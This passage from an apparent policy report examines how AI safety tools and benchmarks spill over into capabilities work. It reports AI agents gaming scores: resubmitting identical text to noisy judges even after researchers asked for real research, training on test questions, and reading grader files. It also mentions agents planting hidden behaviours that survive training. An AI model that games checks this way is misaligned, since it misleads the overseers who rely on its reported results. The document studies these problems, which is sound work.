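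The survey and the forum seem useful from these numbers, but each number comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than the gaps between the numbers. One odd result is that agents with a survey and no internet did better than agents with everything. So the experiment can't show how much a capabilities team would gain by copying the forum rather than running five separate agents.

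Another experiment limited the kinds of training the agents could use. When they could only fine-tune the model on example answers, they closed at most 6% of the gap, even when they could construct any examples they liked. Also letting them use a technique in which the model learns from a version of itself raised this to 18.7%. With no limits, they reached 26.4%. Each condition was again run only once, on one failure, but the differences are much larger than in the previous experiment. Most of the benefit came from letting the agents change how the model learned, which a capabilities researcher would also want them to do.

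### A run on Claude Opus 4.8

Most of these experiments used models with between two and seven billion parameters. To test whether the approach worked on something closer to a commercial product, Chen and colleagues used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved after some initial alignment training but before most of it. They had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, improve it, to imitate the step in Leike's plan where one system aligns its successor.

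The agent worked on all ten failures at once and used Petri audits as its score. It could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets.

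This is a stronger result than the failed production test in April, though the agent had optimised directly for the audit later used to grade it. The paper reports measurements of only these ten failures and says it is unknown whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. The result matters for spillover because the pipeline could work on a nearly current commercial model, and a capabilities team at the same company has the same checkpoints and also wants to improve them.

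The team also ran the ten-failure version on two open models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each run used twelve agents for a week, each with eight GPUs, for a total of about 16,000 GPU-hours. At rental prices of $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, a run would cost between $40,000 and $48,000, before model fees and scoring. Even the smallest budget discussed for Shlegeris's ten employees, $30 million a year, would pay for hundreds of these runs.

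### General parts and safety-specific parts

Very little of this pipeline is about safety. The table lists its main parts, with a judgement of what a capabilities team would have to change in each.

| Part | Purpose in the safety studies | Change needed for capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and sandboxes | Propose methods, write code, run experiments | None |
| Forum, code store and leaderboard | Let agents build on one another's results | None |
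| Literature survey | Collects known methods for a failure | New search topics |
| Training runs | Test each method cheaply on a small model | Perhaps longer runs and larger models |
| Code monitors | Catch cheating and copying from stronger models | Minor changes to the rules |
| Remote evaluator | Hides the answers and returns a score | New benchmarks |
| Safety benchmarks | Define what the agents try to improve | Replacement |
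| Petri audits | Check behaviour in new situations | Replacement or removal |
| Capability check | Rejects methods that damage general ability | Promotion from a check to the goal |

The first six are general and the last three are specific to safety, but the capability check is hard to classify. It is meant to stop a safety method from ruining the model, a safeguard that a capabilities team would rarely need. However, it consists of three capability benchmarks that the evaluator can already run on any model the agents submit. Someone who wanted the agents to improve a model's school mathematics could make GSM8K the target and delete the safety benchmarks.

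The audits are harder to convert to capabilities work, because their scenarios and rating scales describe particular kinds of misbehaviour. On the two larger open models, the evaluator also rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission on the 32-billion-parameter model scored more than twice as high as the winner but was rejected for this reason. A great deal of thought went into such checks, and most of it would not help a capabilities team.

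The April score is also less specific to safety than its purpose suggests. Predicting which reply people prefer is a standard step in training chatbots, and the production test used a dataset about how helpful replies were. If the method had worked, Anthropic would have gained a better way to learn from unreliable labels, which could have made Claude more useful as well as easier to supervise. The research finding would then have spilled over into capabilities, along with the software.

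The agents also automatically record every failed idea, which published research normally leaves out. Wen and colleagues point out that these logs could be used to train future automated researchers. Logs of alignment experiments would presumably teach a model a good deal about running machine-learning experiments in general.

### The same loop with capability scores

Before Anthropic published either study, academic researchers had built something close to what would remain if a capabilities team replaced the safety scores. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, science, use of software tools, creative writing and medical advice, and included GSM8K, which Anthropic used in its capability check.

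The agents started with no code or training data. They searched the web, collected examples, trained the model, looked at the result and tried again. As in Anthropic's pipeline, an AI model checked the work for cheating. It caught agents training on test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded. Nothing in the set-up came from safety research, except arguably the concern about cheating.

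In March 2026 the best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, well below the 51.1% scored by versions that the models' own developers had trained. But agents beat the developers on some narrow tasks. For example, one trained a Google model to score 89% on calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Those agents are now several generations old. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, runs the same benchmark with newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compares them with several systems built specifically to automate this kind of training. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes another open-source example, Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, in which an agent repeatedly improves the initial training of a small language model.

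These projects shorten the counterfactual delay, because a company that wants an automatic loop for raising benchmark scores can start from public code that has nothing to do with its safety team. Wen and colleagues' finding about fixed workflows also implies a shorter delay. If agents do best with a sandbox, a forum, a scorer and few instructions, most of the skill is in the underlying model, and a capabilities team with access to that model could build the rest fairly quickly.

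The software around a model can still affect its performance. Rank and colleagues ran some models in more than one agent scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Anthropic's scaffold and the open-source one. A well-made tool from a safety team could therefore give capabilities researchers a real advantage, or almost none, depending on the model and the tools they already had.

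Replacing the scores would not automatically produce a better general model either. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, where the figure was minus 11.9%. A capabilities team that used one benchmark would run the same risk. Like the safety team, it would need a varied collection of tests, but these are much easier to find for mathematics and coding than for deception.

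### Why easily scored work gains most

Agents in these loops can make progress without a person only if they get feedback on which attempts worked. The August agents proposed 1,601 methods. At an hour each, a researcher would need most of a working year to judge them, while the evaluator judged them as the experiments ran. *takes on automating alignment* cites the April study as part of a wider pattern in which models do especially well on long tasks where they can see when they are making progress.

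Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has one objective measure of success, which Anthropic said made it "unusually well-suited to automation". Most alignment problems have no such measure. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do something terrible if it could, but can't safely test this directly. They have to use substitutes, such as audits and tests on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer about the real danger.

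Agents can game a score that is a poor substitute for the real goal, as Arcadia Impact, another AI safety group, found. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, its researchers describe a loop much like Anthropic's, with four to six Claude agents, a hidden score and a leaderboard. One task was to gather evidence for a blog post, which AI judges then graded. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had detected that the judges' scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text to try for a higher one. They resumed doing this even after the researchers intervened and asked for real research.

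The group's most successful run, however, shows that agents can sometimes do good research without a useful score. Its agents were trying to plant in a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then designed harder tests for themselves and used those to find better methods. The researchers think this went well because the agents could no longer improve their score. But the task did have a goal that was easy to state and test.

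Where scores do matter, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that a shared tool will help capabilities researchers more than safety researchers if capabilities work is easier to measure. The benefits are easiest to compare as uplift, the fraction by which a tool raises the rate of someone's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipeline makes easily scored work ten times as fast and does nothing for the rest. If half of capabilities work is easy to score, a project that used to take 100 days now takes 55, an uplift of about 0.8. If only a fifth of safety work is easy to score, a safety project of the same original length now takes 82 days, an uplift of about 0.2, and 80 of those days go to work the pipeline doesn't speed up.

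Chen and colleagues raise a version of this concern about their own research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and little longer to score. More serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and observing them reliably may take many such runs. The authors worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain".

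Long tasks slow down capabilities research too, since researchers must wait while a model attempts a week's work. But capability problems usually show up in ordinary runs, and about 100 attempts are enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and many more to tell whether a new training method has made it rarer.

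Safety researchers can respond by turning more of their problems into ones with clear scores. Wen and colleagues think the main constraint on alignment research is already moving from inventing methods to designing good tests. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would automatically build a realistic test for a newly discovered failure from a few examples. The tool would let a pipeline speed up a larger share of safety work. With small changes, though, it could presumably also build coding tests from examples of failed coding tasks.

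### What Anthropic released

Anthropic made the code and data from the April study public. According to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the code repository, the release includes the research agent, the dashboard, the scoring server, the leaderboard and several of the human-tuned methods. The code can run on a single machine or on rented cloud GPUs. Its MIT licence allows nearly any use, including in closed-source commercial products. In August Anthropic also released the pipeline for the ten failures, so that others could build on it and align their own models. Both releases therefore include the general parts as well as the safety tests, which affects how a safety team can limit reuse.

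There appears to be no public record of anyone using either release for capabilities research. *TrainExplorer* names the specialised systems Meta-Train, ANDES and AutoTrainess as points of comparison, but not Anthropic's pipeline. This is only weak evidence that nobody has reused the pipeline, since a company could copy the code and change the benchmarks without telling anyone. Capabilities researchers may also have had little reason to reuse it, given the alternatives.

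Neither study reports whether other teams at Anthropic have used the pipeline. Those teams would not need the public release to use it, and the work had already included experiments on two of the company's own models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.8.

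## Inspect: from evaluation software to training environment

Anthropic's agents used scores to choose between training methods. Reinforcement learning also uses scores, but to train a model directly. The model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An evaluation harness already sets tasks and scores the results, so it provides part of what reinforcement learning requires.

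Inspect is the best-documented harness from a safety organisation. The UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released it in May 2024.

### How Inspect works

The institute hoped that a shared platform would make safety testing more consistent around the world, and wanted start-ups, universities, other governments and AI developers to use it, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, says in the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that he wanted governments, researchers and AI labs to have a technical foundation for testing models together. The institute chose the permissive MIT licence, according to Computing's *UK AI Safety Institute releases 'Inspect' toolset to evaluate AI models*, and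 Anthropic later used the same licence for its April pipeline.

The UK AI Security Institute's documentation for *Inspect* divides an evaluation into three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks, usually with a target such as the right answer. The solver produces an answer by calling the model once or by running an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer grades the answer by matching text, asking another model or running custom code. An agent that executes commands also needs a sandbox, which Inspect can create on a local machine or on several cloud services.

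One example in the documentation is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model searches a Linux machine for a hidden piece of text. The model may submit up to three answers and passes if one of them contains the hidden text. Defining the exercise takes about twenty lines of code, because Inspect supplies the agent, its tools and the scorer. Inspect also comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, many of which measure ordinary capabilities. One of them, APPS, has 5,000 Python programming problems.

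Safety organisations have been fairly open about using Inspect. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the group had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework but replaced it with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work. It told the UK AI Security Institute that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes for agents. METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, built its cloud evaluation platform on Inspect.

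There is less evidence about AI developers. Beaumont (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that companies were using the institute's tools, but did not name them. The institute's list of packages built on Inspect includes a benchmarking tool from the chip company Groq, a tool from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, and Anthropic's Petri. Thinking Machines and Amazon also support Inspect in their model-training services. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not among the named users.

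### Turning a test into a reward

Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains open models, writes that "RL environments and agent evals are basically the same thing" (RL is reinforcement learning). Both consist of tasks, software in which the model acts, and rules for scoring it. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) uses this arrangement to train an agent to do machine-learning engineering. The agent submits a program, a sandbox runs it, and the evaluator's score becomes the reward.

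Suppose a safety team writes a coding task in which the model is given a folder containing a program that miscalculates the median of lists with an even number of entries. The team asks the model to fix the program, and the scorer runs hidden tests, returning 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. As an evaluation, the task measures how often the model succeeds. A capabilities team could also train a model on it.

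1. The training software, or trainer, takes the instruction from the dataset and gives it to the model as a prompt.
2. The harness opens eight identical sandboxes, and the model makes a separate attempt in each. It reads the file, edits the code and runs it.
3. The scorer tests all eight programs. Two pass, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s.
4. The trainer subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each one. The successful attempts now have a value of 0.75 and the failures −0.25.
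5. The trainer adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in the two successful attempts become a little more likely and those in the other six a little less likely.
6. It moves on to another task and repeats the process, usually many thousands of times.

Researchers call this method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The standard version also rescales the values in step 4. A team without this kind of trainer could instead save the successful attempts and train a model to imitate them.

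The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score, because every value in step 4 is then zero. With groups of eight attempts, this happens in about 10% of groups if the model solves the task 25% of the time, and in about 92% if it solves the task 1% of the time. A capabilities team therefore needs tasks that the model can sometimes solve, and harder ones as it improves.

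### What the harness doesn't provide

Inspect does not include a trainer. Besides a score for each attempt, a trainer needs the exact sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, and usually the probability the model gave each one. *kernelbench tinker* is a public example of what a team has to add. It connects the tasks, evaluation code and checkers from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU programs, to Thinking Machines' training service and to rented cloud GPUs that run the model's programs.

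Training also takes far more attempts than testing, and slow sandboxes can leave expensive chips idle. NVIDIA built its own software, NeMo Gym, to run thousands of environments at once. Inspect can also use cloud sandboxes, but an evaluation can run overnight without delaying other work.

Cheating is a bigger problem in training than in testing because the model learns to use the loophole, which in an evaluation would only make the result somewhat wrong. In the capture-the-flag example, an agent could pass by pasting every file it found into its answer, if one of them contained the hidden text. A tester who read the transcript would notice, but training would reward the trick. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes checks for such tricks every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 environments. Its developers looked for agents that read the grader's files, downloaded code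 from the web or searched a project's history for the solution. They also looked for large clusters of identical scores, which usually meant that an agent could earn some credit by always giving the same answer.

Safety researchers spend a lot of time thinking about how models cheat, so their scorers may be harder to fool than most. That would also make the scorers more useful for training.

A training team also needs many varied tasks. Inspect's ready-made evaluations could supply some, but a company that trains on a benchmark can no longer trust it as a test. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* describes the current bottleneck as running 100,000 environments, keeping them reliable and feeding them into training.

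The best public evidence of how much work Inspect would save is Apollo's estimate that the features it lacked would take months to build, though Apollo is a small organisation and was not building a training system. A company starting from nothing might save a few months of engineering on sandboxes, agents and scoring. It would still have to build or rent the trainer, find the tasks and keep checking for cheating. A safety team that only adopts Inspect saves the company even less, because capabilities staff could have downloaded it themselves.

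### Tasks written by models

AI models can now write many of the tasks. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 invent small machine-learning research projects. It proposed 1,000 topics, and a search of Hugging Face matched them to real datasets where they needed one. For each surviving topic, GPT-5 wrote a description, some starter code and a script that scored any improvement on it. It then tried the task, and if the code failed, it either used the error message to repair it or started again. This left 555 working environments, and no person had to write or check any of them.

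The check was fairly lenient, since an environment only had to run and return a finite score. GPT-5 never improved on the starter code in 195 of the 555 tasks, even with up to 256 attempts at each. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that many tasks are hard, but some may be badly designed.

The researchers collected about 34,000 records of GPT-5's attempts and kept 17,000, favouring those that beat the starter code. They trained three small Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate the attempts they kept. The models' average scores on MLGym, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9%. On another benchmark, MLAgentBench, the largest model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.42. Each average comes from only three runs, which varied widely. The training did not use reinforcement learning, which Cai and colleagues call a natural next step, but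 the 555 environments already have the prompts, sandboxes and scores it would need.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, did use reinforcement learning, and on work that is harder to score. They took 100 scientific papers and had a model remove individual figures showing results. An agent then had one hour and one-seventh of a GPU to run a version of the experiment and recreate the missing figure. The researchers inspected all 310 of the resulting tasks, called Replica, by hand. They trained on the 242 from machine-learning papers and held out the 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences for testing.

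A simple pass-or-fail test can't measure the quality of such an experiment, so Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a marking guide for each task, and a GPT-5.5 agent spent ten minutes examining the code and results. The grader marked criteria such as whether the experiment tested the paper's claim and whether the agent that ran it had acted honestly. The average mark became the reward.

With this reward, Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that can hand coding work to GPT-5.5. Training ran for 659 steps, with ten tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, for a total of about 53,000 attempts. Given the time limits, these could have taken up to 37,000 hours of sandbox time. Training was also fragile, and performance collapsed after about 50 training steps when the researchers stopped the judge from giving more credit to the more important steps in an attempt.

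Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it had trained on and 60% of the test tasks. Before training, the same model with the same tools was the weakest agent tested. The researchers spent 24 rounds improving GPT-5.5's prompt, but this barely narrowed the gap.

These results depend on the same kind of judge that was used to train Faraday, so Faraday may have learned to score well with the judge as well as to do research. Human experts ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons, but the researchers had picked cases where the judge strongly preferred it. In a separate study of disputed cases, the judge's rankings agreed only weakly with people's, though people did not agree much with each other either.

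Faraday gives some reason to doubt that automation will mainly help with easily scored work. If a model can grade a replicated experiment well enough to train another model, safety researchers could try training an agent on their own experiments in the same way. A capabilities team could use that agent too, since most of Faraday's training was in ordinary machine-learning research.

AI judges can also replace hand-written scorers. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) tests this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. A model trained with the benchmark's own scoring scripts succeeded on 34.9% of tasks, compared with 34.0% for one trained with an AI judge and 33.5% for one trained with an AI judge on automatically generated tasks. Companies that can generate both tasks and scores have less need for a safety team's tests.

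### Documented links with training

Several companies connect Inspect to their training software, but they use it for testing. In Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI*, the developer trains a model in OpenEnv, a framework for reinforcement-learning environments, then tests it with Inspect on tasks kept out of training. Hugging Face advises running the same test before training to see how much the model has improved. Thinking Machines' *Evaluations* recommends Inspect for testing the versions of a model saved during training. Amazon's SageMaker can pass a newly trained model, including one trained by reinforcement learning, directly to Inspect.

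This still counts as spillover, because a developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on Inspect is using a safety institute's software to improve the model. The three companies' manuals describe support for this use, but don't give the number of customers who rely on it or the time it saves them.

Training rewards can sometimes be used as evaluation scores. Hugging Face suggests that an Inspect scorer can reuse the reward from an OpenEnv environment, and a package called *inspect openreward* lets Inspect run existing reinforcement-learning environments and report their rewards as scores.

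The reverse, using an Inspect scorer as the training reward, is technically possible. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a trainer that accepts user-written reward functions, so a programmer could adapt an Inspect scorer to it. Public examples are hard to find, although a company that did this internally would have little reason to announce it. Developers have converted other benchmarks for training, including KernelBench and OSWorld, and Prime Intellect offers bounties for turning popular evaluation suites into environments for both testing and training.

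### Companies that already have a harness

One objection is that AI companies don't need Inspect because they have their own software, and there is good evidence for this. Prime Intellect trained the model in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) with a library that it also uses for evaluation. NVIDIA used NeMo Gym to train its Nemotron models. The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments* describes Prime Intellect's public collection as an attempt to counter the closed systems of the major labs. Cai and colleagues built on MLGym rather than Inspect, and Falck and colleagues wrote a simple harness with five tools. A leading company would probably get a harness almost as soon without Inspect.

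A company that has fallen behind might still want Inspect, as Apollo did despite having its own harness. The company could download Inspect without its safety team's help, but it could not download the team's private tasks. To test whether the company's models can automate research, the team might write 250 realistic machine-learning projects with scorers that are hard to cheat. Falck and colleagues used about that many tasks to train Faraday.

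## SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench: safety tests that became capability targets

A company can optimize for a safety team's test without training on it. If managers want a higher score, staff can choose training data, prompts and scaffolds to raise it, and the company can advertise the result. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to track whether its models could act on their own. METR built RE-Bench to find out whether AI systems could automate AI research. Developers later used scores on both tests to show how capable their systems were.

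### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

Academic researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on a reported problem that somebody later fixed. An agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code without seeing the tests used to grade it. The repaired code must pass both the tests that failed before the original fix and those that already passed.

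OpenAI became interested in the test because of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks from its models. The framework had a category for autonomy, and completing software tasks unaided was a key part of that category's "Medium" risk level. But OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the original test underestimated this ability, because some tasks were close to impossible. One task was based on a report that a function ignored a setting called "copy". To pass the hidden test, the agent's code had to issue a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

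OpenAI had 93 software developers check a random sample of 1,699 tasks to find the sound ones. Three developers separately reviewed each task, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a good solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave a rating of 2 or 3 or reported another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the sample and left about 540 tasks. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a programmer more than an hour and drew the rest at random. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

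GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase was not only due to OpenAI picking easier tasks. OpenAI published its reviewers' labels and worked with SWE-bench's creators on a new harness that made the test easier to run. Anyone who wanted to improve a coding agent could use the test, the labels and the harness.

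OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the code during training. It also pointed out that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of the test ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold (the software around the model).

### A standard figure in model releases

SWE-bench Verified soon became a standard way to advertise a model. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the document published with that model, reports a score of 80.6% for it, next to 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is equivalent to four of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

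Differences that small mean little, partly because developers did not always run the same tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that don't work reliably on its computers. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the real effect to be far smaller. A better scaffold can matter more. Epoch's scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, which uses some of Inspect's tools, and loosened its limits on how much text a model could process.

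SWE-bench Verified also remained in use as a safety test for a while. Anthropic included a hard subset of it among the autonomy evaluations in one of its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. One team could therefore treat a high score as a warning while another used it to promote the model.

### Flawed tasks and leaked solutions

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

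They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In the largest group, the tests required details of the original fix that a programmer could reasonably have done differently. One test imported a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features missing from the description. In one case the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the task described only one.

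If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best models were already at 80.9%, so they had little left to gain by programming better. The 83.6% ceiling is approximate, because OpenAI considered some of the faulty tasks extremely difficult rather than impossible, and it did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

Having seen the answers could help a model solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, and these details matched the project's public release notes.

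OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description. In one example, Gemini did so when given little more than the task's ID. This could have happened without companies deliberately training on the test, because the code came from popular projects that many of them use as training data.

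The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the six-month rise in scores. Memorisation did not necessarily cause that rise, because earlier models had probably seen much of the same code, but a few memorised answers were enough to decide which company ranked first.

### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built by the data company Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

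An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents ran the tests and read the code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

A model that passed every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, and the model may have passed others by luck or from memory. Passing broken tasks is therefore poor evidence of better programming. But they can account for at most about 30 of the 57 points gained, so at least about 27 came from sound tasks.

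The faults also matter for safety, because a test that rejects correct work could hide a dangerous ability, and leaked answers could make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified mainly to avoid underestimating its models, but after 18 months the test had both problems.

### Seven environments for AI research

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, tests work closer to what an AI company's own researchers do. It has seven environments, each with a machine-learning problem, some starting code and a score to improve. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, groups the environments by what the agent must improve: running time, a model's prediction error (its "loss"), or a model's success rate.

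| Environment | What the agent has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast GPU program for one calculation | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with a scrambled input layer | Loss |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict good settings for a large one | Loss |
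| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a language model without some standard operations | Loss |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train an old model to answer questions better | Success rate |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get a language model to solve programming puzzles | Success rate |

METR also measured how well people did. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, a total of 568 hours. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, their time would have cost about $85,000.

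The scoring resembles the "performance gap recovered" measure in Anthropic's April study. The starting code scores 0, and the reference solution, a good solution written by a human expert, scores 1. An agent that improves on the starting code by half as much as the reference solution scores 0.5, and one that beats the reference solution scores above 1. This puts very different tasks on one scale, so their scores can be averaged.

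METR has also used RE-Bench as a pass-or-fail test. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* set the pass mark for each environment at the average score of experts who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. The experts could use AI tools, which may have made their scores a little too high.

### Locus

On November 19, 2025, the start-up Intology (2025) announced Locus, which it called "the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI R&D". As evidence, it reported that Locus had achieved superhuman results on RE-Bench by working for several days with the same resources as people. It also reported leading results on GPU programming and machine-learning engineering.

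METR had paid people to attempt the RE-Bench tasks so that it could measure how close AI systems were to automating research. Intology could use their scores to tell customers, investors and potential employees that its system was better than an expert, which made a stronger advertisement than results on the seven tasks alone.

But beating people on RE-Bench is a narrower achievement than beating them at AI research. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) points out that the test gives agents a fixed number to improve, so it doesn't test whether they can choose which hypothesis to investigate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used RE-Bench as an early warning of automated AI research. It found that Gemini 3 Pro was substantially below the level that would trigger an alert, even though the model's average score of 1.04 was slightly better than that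 of the reference solutions.

Google's average came from five environments, because the other two required internet access. Gemini had 16 attempts at each, lasting up to two hours, and in most environments only the best attempt counted. A model that passes a task in 35% of attempts has a 99.9% chance of passing at least once in 16. The advantage of repeated attempts disappears in research that has no clear score for picking the best one.

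In August 2026, Intology reported that a new version of Locus had scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench, the academic test in which agents train small models (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*). It ran on Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1% without Locus. Intology said the benchmark's creators had verified Locus's result and checked it for cheating. The score was nearly double the best agent's in March, but below the 51.1% achieved by the models' own developers. Locus passed the human baseline only on a modified version of the test, where it scored 51.6% after using more than 4,000 hours of GPU time.

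The 10.6-point gain over Opus 5 alone shows that software around a model can still make it considerably better at AI research. Locus also has commercial uses. Intology reported that it had developed a language model for Bubble, a company that helps people build apps without code, with about 2.8 times fewer errors than before and at less than a hundredth of the cost. None of this shows that RE-Bench helped Intology build Locus. The company may have used the test to guide its engineering, or run it only when it had something to announce.

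### RE-Bench scores since the announcement

General-purpose models soon did well on the test without Locus. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised Google's average score from 1.04 to 1.27 using a mode that gives the model more time to reason. In the fine-tuning environment, it cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds of the human reference solution. Google still found the model below its alert level.

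Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses METR's published logs to list how often 36 models passed. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 97% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62% and GPT-5 in 38%. Oddly, the newer GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in only 25%. The measure is coarse because the test has seven environments, so a model that always fails one of them can lose about 14 percentage points. But Opus 4.6, released only 15 months after the test, almost reached the maximum score.

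Published RE-Bench scores for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find, presumably because the test no longer distinguishes between them. Testers have moved to harder problems. One task in Vals AI's *RSI Index* gives an agent 24 hours and one GPU to write a program that compresses 100 megabytes of text. In a run that cost $443, Claude Fable 5.2 got the text down to 1.2505 bits per byte, close to the 1.2435 achieved by an existing purpose-built program.

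### What developers would have measured instead

Scores on both tests rose quickly after their release, but companies were also spending heavily on coding agents and larger models at the time, so the rise isn't evidence that the tests sped up progress. Scores rose even faster on SWE-bench Pro, which did not begin as a safety test. To show that a safety test sped up progress, one would need some idea of what developers would have done without it.

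It is fairly clear that companies would have worked on coding even without SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench was already one of the most popular coding tests, and the best agents scored 20% on it before OpenAI released Verified. Coding was also becoming one of the most valuable uses of AI, so companies had a strong reason to improve at it. Google's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro include four other coding tests, and OpenAI had a replacement ready on the day it withdrew Verified.

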